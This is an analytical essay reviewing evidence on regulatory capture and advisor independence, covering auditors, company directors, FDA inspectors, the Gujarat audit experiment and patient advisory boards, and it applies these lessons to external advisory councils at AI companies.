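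A firm can reward leniency openly. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, found that a firm may do better by offering regulators good future jobs than by bribing them. Because the hiring is public, it shows serving regulators that the firm keeps its side of the bargain. They concluded that a total ban on such jobs is usually less efficient than a rule that allows or forbids the move depending on what the regulator reported. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that hires a member of its own advisory council, but only if the remaining members believe that leniency earned the job. If the company hired its harshest critic, they would conclude that it rewards strictness.

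### Why cooperation and capture grow from the same conditions

Ayres and Braithwaite expanded their argument in a book, *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which starts from a study of 96 Australian business regulators. Agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms than to prosecute them if they oversaw few firms, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same firms, and recruited many inspectors from the industry. All four make the two sides more likely to meet again, which cooperation requires. They are also typical of a captured agency, and Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that the findings could be explained by either cooperation or capture.

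They explained the overlap with the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each side can cooperate or refuse. A cooperative regulator overlooks technical breaches, and a cooperative firm does more to reduce harm than the letter of the rules requires. In the usual version, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. In a single round, each side does better by refusing, whatever the other does. If the game repeats and each side copies the other's last move, cooperation can last when both value next year at more than 0.67 of this year, the higher of the two thresholds (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 and (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 0.67. An evaluator and a company that both value next year at 0.8 of this year meet this condition.

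A regulator that grows fond of a firm may give some weight to its interests. Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that this weakens the temptation to be needlessly harsh with a firm that is behaving well, which helps cooperation. It also weakens the will to punish cheating, which is what keeps the firm honest. In the textbook game, punishing a cheating firm raises the regulator's own payoff by 1 and cuts the firm's by 4, so over a single round, a regulator that gives the firm's interests more than a fifth of the total weight would rather let the cheating pass. Ayres and Braithwaite called some capture desirable, meaning sympathy that removes the needless harshness and leaves the punishment intact. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, such sympathy is not capture.

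The usual precautions against capture are to rotate staff, narrow their discretion and have one agency cover many industries, but all three also make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed adding a third party instead, an arrangement they called tripartism. A public interest group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. The group could punish the firm directly, or make trouble for a regulator who failed to. In their simplest example, workplace safety, an elected union representative goes round the factory with the inspector, receives the report, and can pursue the case if the inspector drops it. Most Australian states had moved in roughly this direction.

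In the numerical example, rotation shortens the horizon, whereas a third party raises the chance of exposure and lets the relationship continue. Adding a third party looks better suited to AI evaluation, where an outsider may need months to learn how a company's systems work. But somebody has to watch the third party too. Ayres and Braithwaite relied on competition for this, so that rival groups, or rivals within the group, could accuse its representatives of selling out and replace them. They also insisted that a group without money or expertise would achieve little, and they described their case as "purely theoretical". A developer would probably also object that a campaign group with access to everything the developer's evaluators see could leak trade secrets or dangerous technical details.

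### Influences that need no bargain

An advisor who has never thought about renewal may still change over the years. Some of the change should be towards strictness, because the advisor learns where the company's problems tend to be. An evaluator on a fifth visit knows which tests the company tends to skip and what it promised on the fourth. People in the accounting industry have similarly defended close ties with clients by arguing that an auditor who knows the business can handle its complexities better. Familiarity does help advisors find faults, but they may still not report them.

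A shared outlook can make a knowledgeable advisor softer. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, used "cultural capture" to explain why American bank regulators had sided with the banks so often before 2007 when few of them seemed corrupt. In Kwak's account, people trust those they regard as part of their own group, adopt the opinions of those with higher status, and avoid hurting those they see regularly. At one large bank in 2010, an executive mistook a visitor from the bank's regular regulator for a member of the new consumer protection bureau. The visitor replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak also quoted a blogger who felt "corrupted, a little" after a friendly meeting at the US Treasury, where the only gift was cookies.

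Kwak expected the effect to be strongest when overseers resemble the people they oversee and know them socially, when the industry has high status and a purpose the overseers admire, and when the questions are too technical to settle on the evidence. AI testing seems to meet most of these conditions. But contact doesn't inherently favour the company. Regulators hear more from banks than from borrowers because banks can afford to send someone every month. An advisor who spent as much time with the families of harmed users as with product managers would feel pressure from both.

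Kwak conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that cultural capture is hard to demonstrate because regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes. For *I just cannot get you out of my head* (2014), Veltrop and de Haan surveyed supervisors at two Dutch financial authorities. Supervisors who had worked in finance were more likely to identify with the sector, and those who identified with it performed their supervisory tasks less well. A strong identity as a professional supervisor reduced the effect. These findings support the first of Kwak's channels, but they concern careers before the supervisors took up the post and do not show that years of supervising banks had the same result.

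An advisor can also become biased without admiring the company. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argued that most auditors who approve bad accounts don't know they are doing anything wrong, and that they get there gradually. In the first year, the auditor accepts a practice that the rules barely allow. In the second, objecting to something slightly worse would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will correct it, and by the fourth the two are hiding it together. An evaluator who accepted a weak safety test last year would be in the same position if the company presented a weaker one this year. Investigators who look for an incriminating email may find nothing, since nobody intended to deceive.

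*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that help to separate bias from bargaining. In the first, professional auditors judged five deliberately ambiguous sets of accounts. Those who imagined the firm had hired them approved 29 per cent, against 21 per cent among those who imagined working for an outside investor. In the second, volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company that independent experts had valued at $14 million. Each advisor then gave a private estimate, with extra pay for accuracy. Sellers' advisors still averaged $17.6 million and buyers' advisors $9.8 million. The buyers' advisors believed their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

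Payment terms, which for some advisors included the prospect of future business, affected what advisors said publicly but made no significant difference to their private estimates. In the third experiment, which tested acquaintance, a few minutes of friendly conversation with the client had no significant effect either. Taking a side was apparently enough to bias an advisor. These sessions were with strangers, so they provide little evidence about friendships that last for years. But they suggest that an advisor may be biased from the first day, in which case a short term of office would not help much.

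### Selection and departure

A board can become softer even if no member does. Suppose six of its twelve members object often and six seldom do. Each year, two of the frequent objectors leave, because the company does not renew them or because they are tired of losing arguments, and the company replaces them with agreeable people. After three years, no frequent objectors remain. Something similar happens in auditing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cited research showing that clients are more likely to change auditors after a critical report.

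Slow departures of this kind also distort comparisons between old and new advisors. Long-serving members may be mild because the company kept the mild ones, or strict because only the most stubborn critics could bear to stay.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What should change the advice | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain over future dealings | Years remaining, security of access, chance of exposure | Years already served |
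| Learning | Familiarity with the company's systems and past promises | Who pays |
| Shared outlook | Time spent with company staff compared with the people affected | A guaranteed contract or a better offer from elsewhere |
| Unconscious bias | Being on the company's side at all; earlier approvals to defend | Rewards for accuracy, distant penalties |
| Selection and departure | Who joins and who leaves | Time served by any one member |

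An advisor who softens a report as part of a bargain knows that it is soft, so a private memo or an anonymous survey should reveal a harsher opinion than the published one. The advisor's published reports should also become blunter in the last year of a fixed term. If the cause is a shared outlook or unconscious bias, the private opinion is soft too, and the approaching end of a contract doesn't make the reports blunter. Detecting selection requires following individual members, because each member's rate of objection stays level while the board's average falls. If advisors are learning, their complaints should grow more specific and refer more often to earlier promises.

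Comparing private and public opinions probably works best early in a relationship, because people tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. Kwak thought that this helped regulators serve their own interests without feeling that they had sold out. An evaluator who tones down a report in the first year to keep a contract may sincerely believe the milder version by the third year.

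## Do directors, auditors and inspectors lose independence over time?

Advisory boards at AI companies are few and new, but researchers have compared thousands of company directors, auditors and inspectors. An auditor who has served a company for ten years usually differs from a new one in more than length of service. The company chose the auditor and pays the fee, and the auditor knows the managers personally. Any of these factors might soften a report. Studies disagree partly because some measure one factor and draw conclusions about another.

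### Who chooses and pays: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years running. But some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements. Auditors and plants admitted that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (then about $200 to $300), while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

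Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly picked 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. Under the new rules, a lottery decided which auditor went to which plant, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the report said. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, as measured by these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

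Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that only 41 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

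The new rules cut false reports of this kind by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 in every 100 readings. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the result cannot be explained by honest auditors volunteering for the scheme. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues favoured unconscious bias as an explanation, but that is less likely in Gujarat, because an auditor who reports truthfully at one plant and invents a reading at another in the same season probably knows the reading is false.

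About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That is a large reduction, since for one common measure of organic waste in water, 0.13 standard deviations equalled 89 per cent of the legal limit. The improvement was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few old-rule plants with very high readings account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues thought these readings were genuine because the plants had a history of violations.

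The plants had good reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of the sampled plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits would presumably have changed much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

The experiment cannot show which of the new rules improved the audits, because every plant in the scheme got all of them together. The sample was too small to test each rule separately, and some would have been nearly useless alone. A flat fee without the lottery would leave plants free to shop for a lenient auditor. With a generous fee but no back-checks, plants could still bribe auditors, and with a lottery but too low a fee, auditors could not afford to take the measurements. There is some evidence about individual rules. Reported pollution at new-rule plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation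 as soon as accuracy affected auditors' pay, although the researchers had not randomised that change. Auditors also became more accurate at old-rule plants after a recent back-check, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. The lottery would also have separated many auditors from plants they knew, so part of the improvement may have come from breaking personal ties.

Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from staying with a plant for more than three years, yet 29 per cent of readings were false. A term limit encourages bluntness only if the auditor has nothing else to gain from leniency. An auditor who had to leave one plant still needed work at others, and a reputation for leniency helped to get it.

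### Auditors and inspectors who return to the same site

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay staff. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a Pakistani factory that auditors had certified only weeks earlier. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses the records of one of the largest auditing firms, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compares audits of the same factory so that differences between factories do not distort the result.

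The average audit listed 6.5 violations. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer, or about 6.2. When the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, teams reported 8 per cent fewer, or about 5.9. Both effects are modest. All-female teams reported about 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, a larger difference than the one for returning auditors.

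Experience in the job had the opposite effect to familiarity with the factory. Teams with a longer-serving member reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. Teams that had taken more training courses also reported more. A client who wants a strict audit should therefore probably ask for an experienced auditor who has never visited that factory, and a rule limiting years in the profession would remove some of the most effective auditors.

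Nobody repeated these audits to check their accuracy, so a shorter list of violations might mean a safer factory. Lists got shorter with each visit, presumably in part because factories fixed what earlier auditors had found. Short and colleagues adjusted for the number of previous audits, which deals with much of this problem. The auditing firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is unlikely to have deliberately sent friendly ones back to favoured clients, but it did not assign them at random.

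In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) instead looked at whether medical devices were recalled after Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators inspected the US factories that made them. Ball argued in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that recalls are harder to manipulate than violation counts. Recalls are an imperfect measure because manufacturers start most of them themselves, but an inspector cannot erase a recall by writing a more lenient report.

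*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* used data on 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years. According to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, an inspection was a good guide to later recalls only when the investigator was visiting the plant for the first time. The risk of a recall was 21 per cent higher after the same investigator's second inspection and 57 per cent higher after the third. The 57 per cent figure is much less certain because the paper's appendix lists only 171 third visits, compared with 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits.

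FDA investigators are government employees whom the plant neither chooses nor pays, so a wish to keep a client's business cannot explain the pattern. This makes it some of the better evidence that familiarity matters even when no money comes from the company. But the FDA does not assign investigators at random, and it may send the same person back to plants with known problems, which would have more recalls anyway. It is also unclear whose behaviour changes. Siemsen suggested that a plant's managers may relax their standards once they know the investigator, even if the investigator stays as strict as ever.

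The researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. That looks cheap if repeat visits cause the extra recalls, as the estimate assumes. The FDA could either never send an investigator to the same plant twice or only avoid sending the same one twice in a row. The second option would let an investigator return later with some knowledge of the plant.

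### Financial auditors and compulsory rotation

Legislators have argued for decades about whether company auditors should have to rotate. When the US Congress rewrote the rules after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms. Congress instead required only that the partner in charge change every five years. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required listed companies to change firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases.

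Research has not settled whether audits get worse the longer an auditor serves. Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) found that companies reported higher-quality earnings when their auditors had served longer. Carey and Simnett (2006) found signs of worse auditing under long-serving partners. Huang and Hilary (2018), in *Zombie Board*, a study of company directors, cite both papers and three others, published between 2005 and 2015, in which audit quality rose in the early years and then fell.

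Studies conflict partly because some measure how long the audit firm has kept the client and others how long the partner in charge has. A firm can keep a client for thirty years while the partner changes six times, so a long relationship between firms need not be a long one between people. Researchers also rarely know whether an audit was right, and have to infer its quality from signs such as unusual accounting estimates. Because critical auditors tend to lose clients, the relationships that last may be those with orderly companies that gave the auditor little to criticise. Their accounts would look good even if the auditor had become lenient.

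Compulsory rotation avoids part of the selection problem because the rule sets the date of departure. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied China, where partners must rotate, and found that auditors made clients correct their accounts more often in the outgoing partner's final year and the incoming partner's first. The new partner presumably brings a fresh view. The outgoing partner has little left to gain from pleasing the client and knows that a colleague will soon review the files. Both increases fit the bargaining theory, but the one in the final year also suggests that partners had let some errors pass in earlier years.

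### Directors who stay for a long time

A board of directors resembles an ethics board more closely than an auditor does, because both boards are small groups that meet managers a few times a year and give their opinion of the managers' plans. Directors have far more power than ethics board members, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. "Independent" also has a narrower meaning for directors than it does elsewhere, usually only that a director has no job at the company and no financial or family ties to it or its chief executive.

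Under the British corporate governance code, a director can stay on the board after nine years, and the board can still call them independent if it gives a good explanation. In France, directors lose their independent status after 12 years, and the European Commission recommends a maximum of three terms or 12 years. Hong Kong's limit is nine years unless shareholders vote otherwise.

Huang and Hilary tested whether boards get worse as their directors serve longer, using data on 2,222 American companies from 1998 to 2010. They compared the average tenure of each board's outside directors with the company's market value relative to its assets. This ratio rose with average tenure up to about ten years and then fell. Financial reporting quality, acquisition returns and control of executive pay followed the same pattern, and these are closer than market value to what oversight is supposed to achieve.

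The effect on value was small. Moving a board's average tenure from five years to seven raised the predicted ratio of market value to assets from 1.697 to 1.720. The effect also varied between companies, which helps explain both sides of the argument about experienced directors. Boards with short tenure did worse only at companies that outsiders found hard to understand, judging by how few analysts followed them or how often analysts disagreed or got their forecasts wrong. At such companies, a director needs years to learn enough to ask useful questions. Boards with long tenure generally did worse where the chief executive was powerful, for instance as founder or board chair. An AI company with a dominant founder and products that few outsiders understand would seem to have both problems.

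Poor performance may lead to long board tenure, because companies that are doing badly may struggle to attract new directors. To get round this problem, Huang and Hilary studied the sudden deaths of 151 outside directors, from causes such as heart attacks and accidents. If a death moved the board's average tenure away from ten years, the share price fell 1.4 per cent relative to the market over three days. If it moved the average towards ten years, the price rose 1 per cent. Sudden deaths are close to random, but the test relies on investors judging the loss correctly within days, and on the two groups of directors not differing in other ways that mattered.

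This supports a nine-year limit less than it might appear to, because the peak of about ten years is an average for the whole board. A board at the peak usually has several members well past nine years. If every director left at nine years and departures were evenly spaced, the average would be about four and a half years, which is before the peak, while boards are still learning. The curve also measures benefit to shareholders. An advisor who is supposed to protect teenagers or patients might do that job best at a point when the company's share price would be higher without them.

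The mix of old and new members also seems to matter. Long average tenure hurt a company's value more when the directors had all served for about the same time. This was a secondary result, and the corresponding pattern for profits was too weak to be reliable. Still, a board with two or three veterans and some recent arrivals may get most of the benefit of experience with less deference.

### Directors whom the chief executive brought in

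Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, thought the important question was who was chief executive when a director joined. They used "co-opted" for directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. This is narrower than Selznick's co-optation because it depends only on dates. In about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies between 1996 and 2010, 69 per cent of directors were formally independent and 47 per cent were co-opted, so many were both.

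Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the share price has done badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link was weaker on boards with more co-opted directors, meaning those who joined after the chief executive took office. It weakened by about two-thirds when the co-opted share of the board rose by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between five and eight co-opted directors on a board of ten, and it nearly vanished on fully co-opted boards. Chief executives with co-opted boards also earned more, without a closer link between pay and results. The share of formally independent directors explained little of this. Independent directors who joined under the chief executive behaved much like other co-opted directors, while those who were there before the chief executive were associated with stricter oversight.

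Here, the strict directors are the ones who have served longer than the chief executive. A study that looked only at years on the board would group them with friends whom a chief executive appointed 15 years earlier.

The main weakness is the measure of dismissals. Companies seldom announce that they have fired a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues counted any departure before the age of 60, which includes some people who left for a better job. Successful chief executives also stay longer and so appoint more of the board, but the result held after adjusting for time in office. A 2002 change in the stock exchanges' rules allowed a partial test. Companies without a majority of independent directors had to appoint some, and these new directors all counted as co-opted because they joined under the existing chief executive. The results mostly held, so the reform may have made some boards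 easier for chief executives to manage, although it was meant to make boards more independent.

Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found another way such reforms can fall short. When new rules forced companies to have more independent boards, chief executives became more closely connected to the other top executives, through appointments and existing social ties. This did not happen where the chief executive had gained social ties to the independent directors, so ties to executives apparently substituted for ties to directors.

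A friendly board may also be useful. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted directors with more innovation, possibly because managers take more risks when a failed project is less likely to cost them their jobs. But outside advisors to a company that makes body cameras or chatbots are not necessarily there to give it more freedom to take risks.

### Personal ties

Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, studied social ties among directors of large American companies who passed the usual tests of independence. The ties included a shared university, home region or period of military service. By the conventional definition, 87 per cent of boards were independent, but only 62 per cent were once social ties were also considered. Companies whose boards met the stricter definition paid their chief executives less, and tied both pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

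A comparison like this cannot show that the ties caused the difference. Engelberg, Gao and Parsons (2012), in *The Price of a CEO's Rolodex*, found that each additional connection to an executive or director outside the company was worth about $17,000 to a chief executive, and that this premium had little to do with how well the company was governed. Companies may therefore be paying more for useful contacts. That would not obviously explain why well-connected chief executives were also safer in their jobs when performance was poor, so favouritism may still be part of the explanation.

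Friends can also be good appointments. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking*, noted that a chief executive may know which candidates are competent, and may tell a friendly director things they would not tell a stranger. This openness matters for any advisor who depends on managers for information, because a company could respond to a board of determined strangers by sharing less with them.

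These ties mostly date from before the director joined, so they are evidence about who gets selected, not about what happens to two strangers who meet every quarter for ten years. The repeat visits of factory auditors and FDA investigators come closer to that situation, but no one in either case measured whether the people had become friendly.

### How far this applies to unpaid advisors

The main comparisons varied different things:

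| Study | Time with the same organisation | Who chooses or pays | Personal ties | How the difference arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Already capped at three years | Changed, with back-checks added | Probably disrupted | Lottery |
| Short and colleagues | Earlier visit or none | Factory or brand | Not measured | Staffing and clients' decisions |
| Ball and colleagues | First or later visit | The state throughout | Not measured | FDA scheduling |
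| Huang and Hilary | Board's average tenure | Not compared | Not measured | Ordinary turnover and sudden deaths |
| Coles and colleagues | Not the main comparison | Appointed before or after the chief executive | Not measured | Ordinary turnover and a rule change |
| Hwang and Kim | Not compared | Not compared | Shared background or none | Companies' own appointments |

The strongest causal evidence is on who chooses and pays auditors, because only the Gujarat study used a lottery. That study showed the value of combining outside selection, outside payment and checks on accuracy, but not the value of each separately. The evidence that familiarity weakens independence is suggestive, and the evidence on total years served is mixed.

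Many advisors to technology companies are unpaid, so a central fund would not change much for them. But they still depend on the company for their seats, briefings and next invitations. A professional body or regulator could appoint them instead, which, like the lottery, would take the choice away from the company. The appointments would not have to be random. Gujarat's lottery chose among certified auditors who could all do roughly the same job, whereas a council on teenagers' mental health needs particular specialists.

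Back-checks are harder to apply to advice about AI. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the dust again, but nobody can re-measure the OpenAI council's judgement about emotional dependence. Some of the advice rests on facts that a second team could check, such as how many minors got past ChatGPT's age checks.

The measure that Coles and colleagues used is based on appointment dates, so it would count any board created under a company's current chief executive as entirely co-opted from the first day. That would have included Axon's ethics board, which still opposed the Taser drone. People with outside careers and reputations may be harder to co-opt than directors who earn a good part of their income from the seat. The comparison with directors also fails for members who predate the chief executive. Such directors can be strict because removing them takes some trouble,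 whereas Twitter's council predated Elon Musk and his company dissolved it with an email.

The FDA investigators are the closest match to unpaid advisors, since the company did not pay them either. If familiarity reduces the value of their inspections, refusing a fee does not fully protect an advisor's independence. But investigators visit a plant occasionally to apply written rules, while an ethics board may need a year just to learn what the company is building. Fixed, staggered terms would probably suit such a board better than rapid rotation, if someone other than the company picks the replacements.

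## What happened when patients advised drug companies and regulators for years?

Unlike most auditors and directors, patients who advise on drug research have to live with the results. Some have been advising since the late 1980s, long enough to show how years of contact changed them. Most started with no scientific credentials and no right to attend the meetings where researchers made decisions.

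### AIDS activists and American drug research

In the mid-1980s, Americans with AIDS had few treatments and little time to live. Activists first attacked the FDA for being slow to approve experimental drugs, and set up "buyers' clubs" to import unproven ones. By the end of the decade, they had turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, because faster approval would help little if there were hardly any drugs to approve. Epstein's *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) explains how they got scientists to take them seriously, and his book *Impure Science* (1996) covers the same history.

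They began by learning the science. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for members of ACT UP, the main protest group. A virologist on the NIH's trials network recalled that Harrington's first lecture to the researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but said Harrington later became an important contributor.

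The activists probably needed leverage as well as knowledge. More than a thousand people protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and again at the NIH in 1990. The activist Peter Staley said in MEAction's interview *The Inside/Outside Strategy* that officials agreed to meetings in the hope of preventing more demonstrations, and that the activists' expertise then kept them in those meetings. Researchers also needed patients to join trials and follow the rules, and Epstein noted that activists had persuaded researchers they could deliver or withhold that cooperation. Few advisors to technology companies have had anything the companies needed as much as researchers needed patients' cooperation.

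The activists' main scientific argument was about whom researchers should allow into trials. Many researchers wanted similar patients who had taken no other drugs, since this made the results easier to interpret. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, had already tried one drug, so he could not join a trial of another that might have saved his sight. Such rules led some patients to lie about their history or secretly take other medicines, which spoiled the trial data. The activists sided with the medical statisticians who already believed that trials should resemble ordinary practice. Researchers began admitting a wider range of patients and letting them take other medicines during a trial.

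Harrington (2012), in *Reforming NIH AIDS Research, Boosting the Budget, and Revitalizing the Basic Science*, credits ACT UP's pressure with two policy changes. The "parallel track," introduced in 1989, gave experimental drugs to people who could not enter a trial. Accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, lets the FDA approve a drug on early signs that it will probably work. From 1990, activists and people with AIDS also joined all the research committees of the NIH's trials network, with full votes.

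### How the insiders and outsiders split

ACT UP had always had members who opposed meeting with officials. Others resented that the activists with the best access were mostly white men. In January 1992, a group of its treatment specialists, including Harrington and Staley, left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). The new group continued to protest. Five days after the split, according to its *TAG at Ten*, eight members chained themselves to trucks outside the drug company Astra over the price of one of its medicines.

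The activists were also willing to offend the NIH officials they worked with, even after three years inside the agency's trials network. In April 1992, Harrington had a lymph node biopsy, and the laboratory of Anthony Fauci, the government's leading AIDS scientist, examined the tissue. That July, Harrington and a colleague published a critical review of the whole NIH AIDS programme, based on 2,625 grants and contracts. They said Fauci had a conflict of interest because he ran both the office that coordinated AIDS research and the institute that received most of the money. Congress adopted their recommendations in 1993 despite Fauci's lobbying, and he left the coordinating office. This is Harrington's own account, but the law and Fauci's departure are matters of record.

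Several leading activists, who had once mocked researchers' devotion to "clean data", came to want stricter trials. This change caused an open fight in 1994, which *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* (Thomas, 1994) reported in the magazine *POZ*. Hoffmann-La Roche had a promising new drug, saquinavir. TAG discouraged the FDA from inviting an application for accelerated approval and proposed a large trial to find out whether adding the drug delayed illness or death. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a patient group in San Francisco, wanted approval as soon as possible, even if nobody yet knew how well the drug worked. An anonymous leaflet called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite".

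Epstein found "little or no evidence" that the insiders had been co-opted in any fundamental sense, but thought that years on the committees had almost inevitably moved them closer to the researchers' way of thinking. That could be what Kwak calls cultural capture. But the insiders also had reasons for their position that an outsider could check. Earlier AIDS drugs had proved only slightly effective, and doctors still did not know when to start or stop them. Roche had promised further studies when the FDA approved its previous AIDS drug, ddC, but had not carried them out after tens of millions of dollars in sales. TAG's proposal would also have required more money and time from the company. If long contact had biased TAG, the bias was towards scientists rather than drug companies. Thomas observed that TAG's opponents were the ones in the unfamiliar position of defending multinational firms.

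The split may have helped both camps. Staley and Harrington once met Burroughs Wellcome, which made the expensive AIDS drug AZT, over what one of them called "a very nice lunch". A Schneps Media review of Sarah Schulman's history of ACT UP says Staley thought the company was so welcoming because it was afraid of the street protesters. When talking failed to bring down the price, activists got into the company's headquarters and later the New York Stock Exchange. The company cut the price by 20 per cent within days of the Stock Exchange protest in September 1989, although it was also under political pressure. An advisory council without a protest movement behind it could have met the company but would not have had the protesters' leverage.

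### Patient-run advisory boards

Drug companies responded to patient activism partly by setting up their own advisory boards and choosing which patients sat on them. In the 1990s, patients responded by creating community advisory boards that they ran themselves. *How Patients Can Contribute to the Assessments of Health Technologies* describes a typical board as 10 to 20 patients or carers appointed by their own organisations. In 2016, EURORDIS, a European alliance of rare-disease organisations, launched the EuroCAB programme to help patients create more of these boards.

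The rules address several weaknesses of the technology companies' boards. Under the charter that EURORDIS asks companies to sign, the patient network, not the company, chooses the board's members. Patients and the company set the agenda together, although *Engaging Patients (2019)*, an earlier description of the programme, describes patients setting it alone. One board can advise several companies working on the same disease, so a company that dislikes its advice cannot easily replace it with a friendlier group. The members also have less reason to worry about losing any one company's goodwill.

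Meetings last two to four days, usually under confidentiality agreements, and members may also have to sign a document meant to prevent insider trading. Participants' names and the agendas are public, so an outsider can learn that a board discussed a drug's price, but not what the board said about it. The charter promises members the same information that researchers and regulators get, and commits companies to communicate trial results, whether good or bad. The charter is not legally binding, and if a company breaks it, EURORDIS starts "good faith discussions".

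Paying the advisory boards has been awkward. In *EuroCAB, EURORDIS's programme for Community Advisory Boards*, Houÿez (2021) explained that the boards invoiced the companies they met and then funded EURORDIS's work on the programme. EURORDIS had a 33 per cent cap on industry money and had decided not to collect the fees directly. Houÿez admitted that the arrangement was less transparent than he wanted and that some patient federations had trouble covering the costs. EURORDIS therefore handed the management to EUPATI Spain, a patient organisation that could take the companies' money directly. This made the payments easier to follow, but the boards still depended on them.

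By November 2021, the programme had held 20 meetings over four years, at which patients discussed 43 products with 22 companies and reviewed 36 trial plans. These figures show that companies came, but not that they changed anything. Houÿez also gave three examples of what the programme had achieved:

- The cystic fibrosis board sent unrequested concerns about a new product to the chair of the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines, who replied in three days.
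- The Duchenne muscular dystrophy board advised the company Biophytis on improving a complicated trial. Biophytis had been struggling to get the FDA's permission to test the drug, and Houÿez said that the discussions helped to convince the agency.
- An unnamed company criticised the choice of board members and insisted on setting the agenda. EURORDIS intervened, and the company backed down.

The cystic fibrosis case is closest to what Bovens called diagonal accountability, because the patients took their concerns to a body with power over the company. The Duchenne advice may have improved the trial, but it also gave the company what it wanted, so it is little evidence that the board could have stopped a bad trial. The third case is good evidence that the appointment rule matters, because a company tried to get round it. All three accounts come from the programme's own staff, who had an obvious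 interest in showing success, and none compares a patient-run board with a company-run one.

### Company money and patient organisations

Many patient organisations take money from drug companies, whether or not they also advise those companies. McCoy and colleagues (2017) examined 104 of the largest in the United States and found that at least 86 (83 per cent) received money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. At least 37 had a current or former industry executive on their board. Among the 59 organisations whose industry funding could be estimated, 23 had received at least $1 million, but only 11 got a tenth or more of their income from industry. Most of the large groups could therefore have survived without the money, though losing $1 million would still have hurt them.

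Whether the money changes what these groups say is much less certain. Fabbri, Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations*, searched for every study on the subject and found 26 that met their criteria. Only four looked at the link between funding and an organisation's positions or information:

| Issue | Groups with industry money | Groups without it |
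|---|---|---|
| European plan to let drug companies give the public more information | 6 of 6 in favour | 0 of 5 in favour |
| US guideline to reduce harm from opioids | 4 of 9 in favour | 15 of 17 in favour |
| Possible harms of breast screening mentioned on websites, out of 17 | 3.7 on average | 10 on average |
| Plan to reduce US Medicare spending on certain drugs | 110 of the 147 groups opposed had industry money | Not compared |

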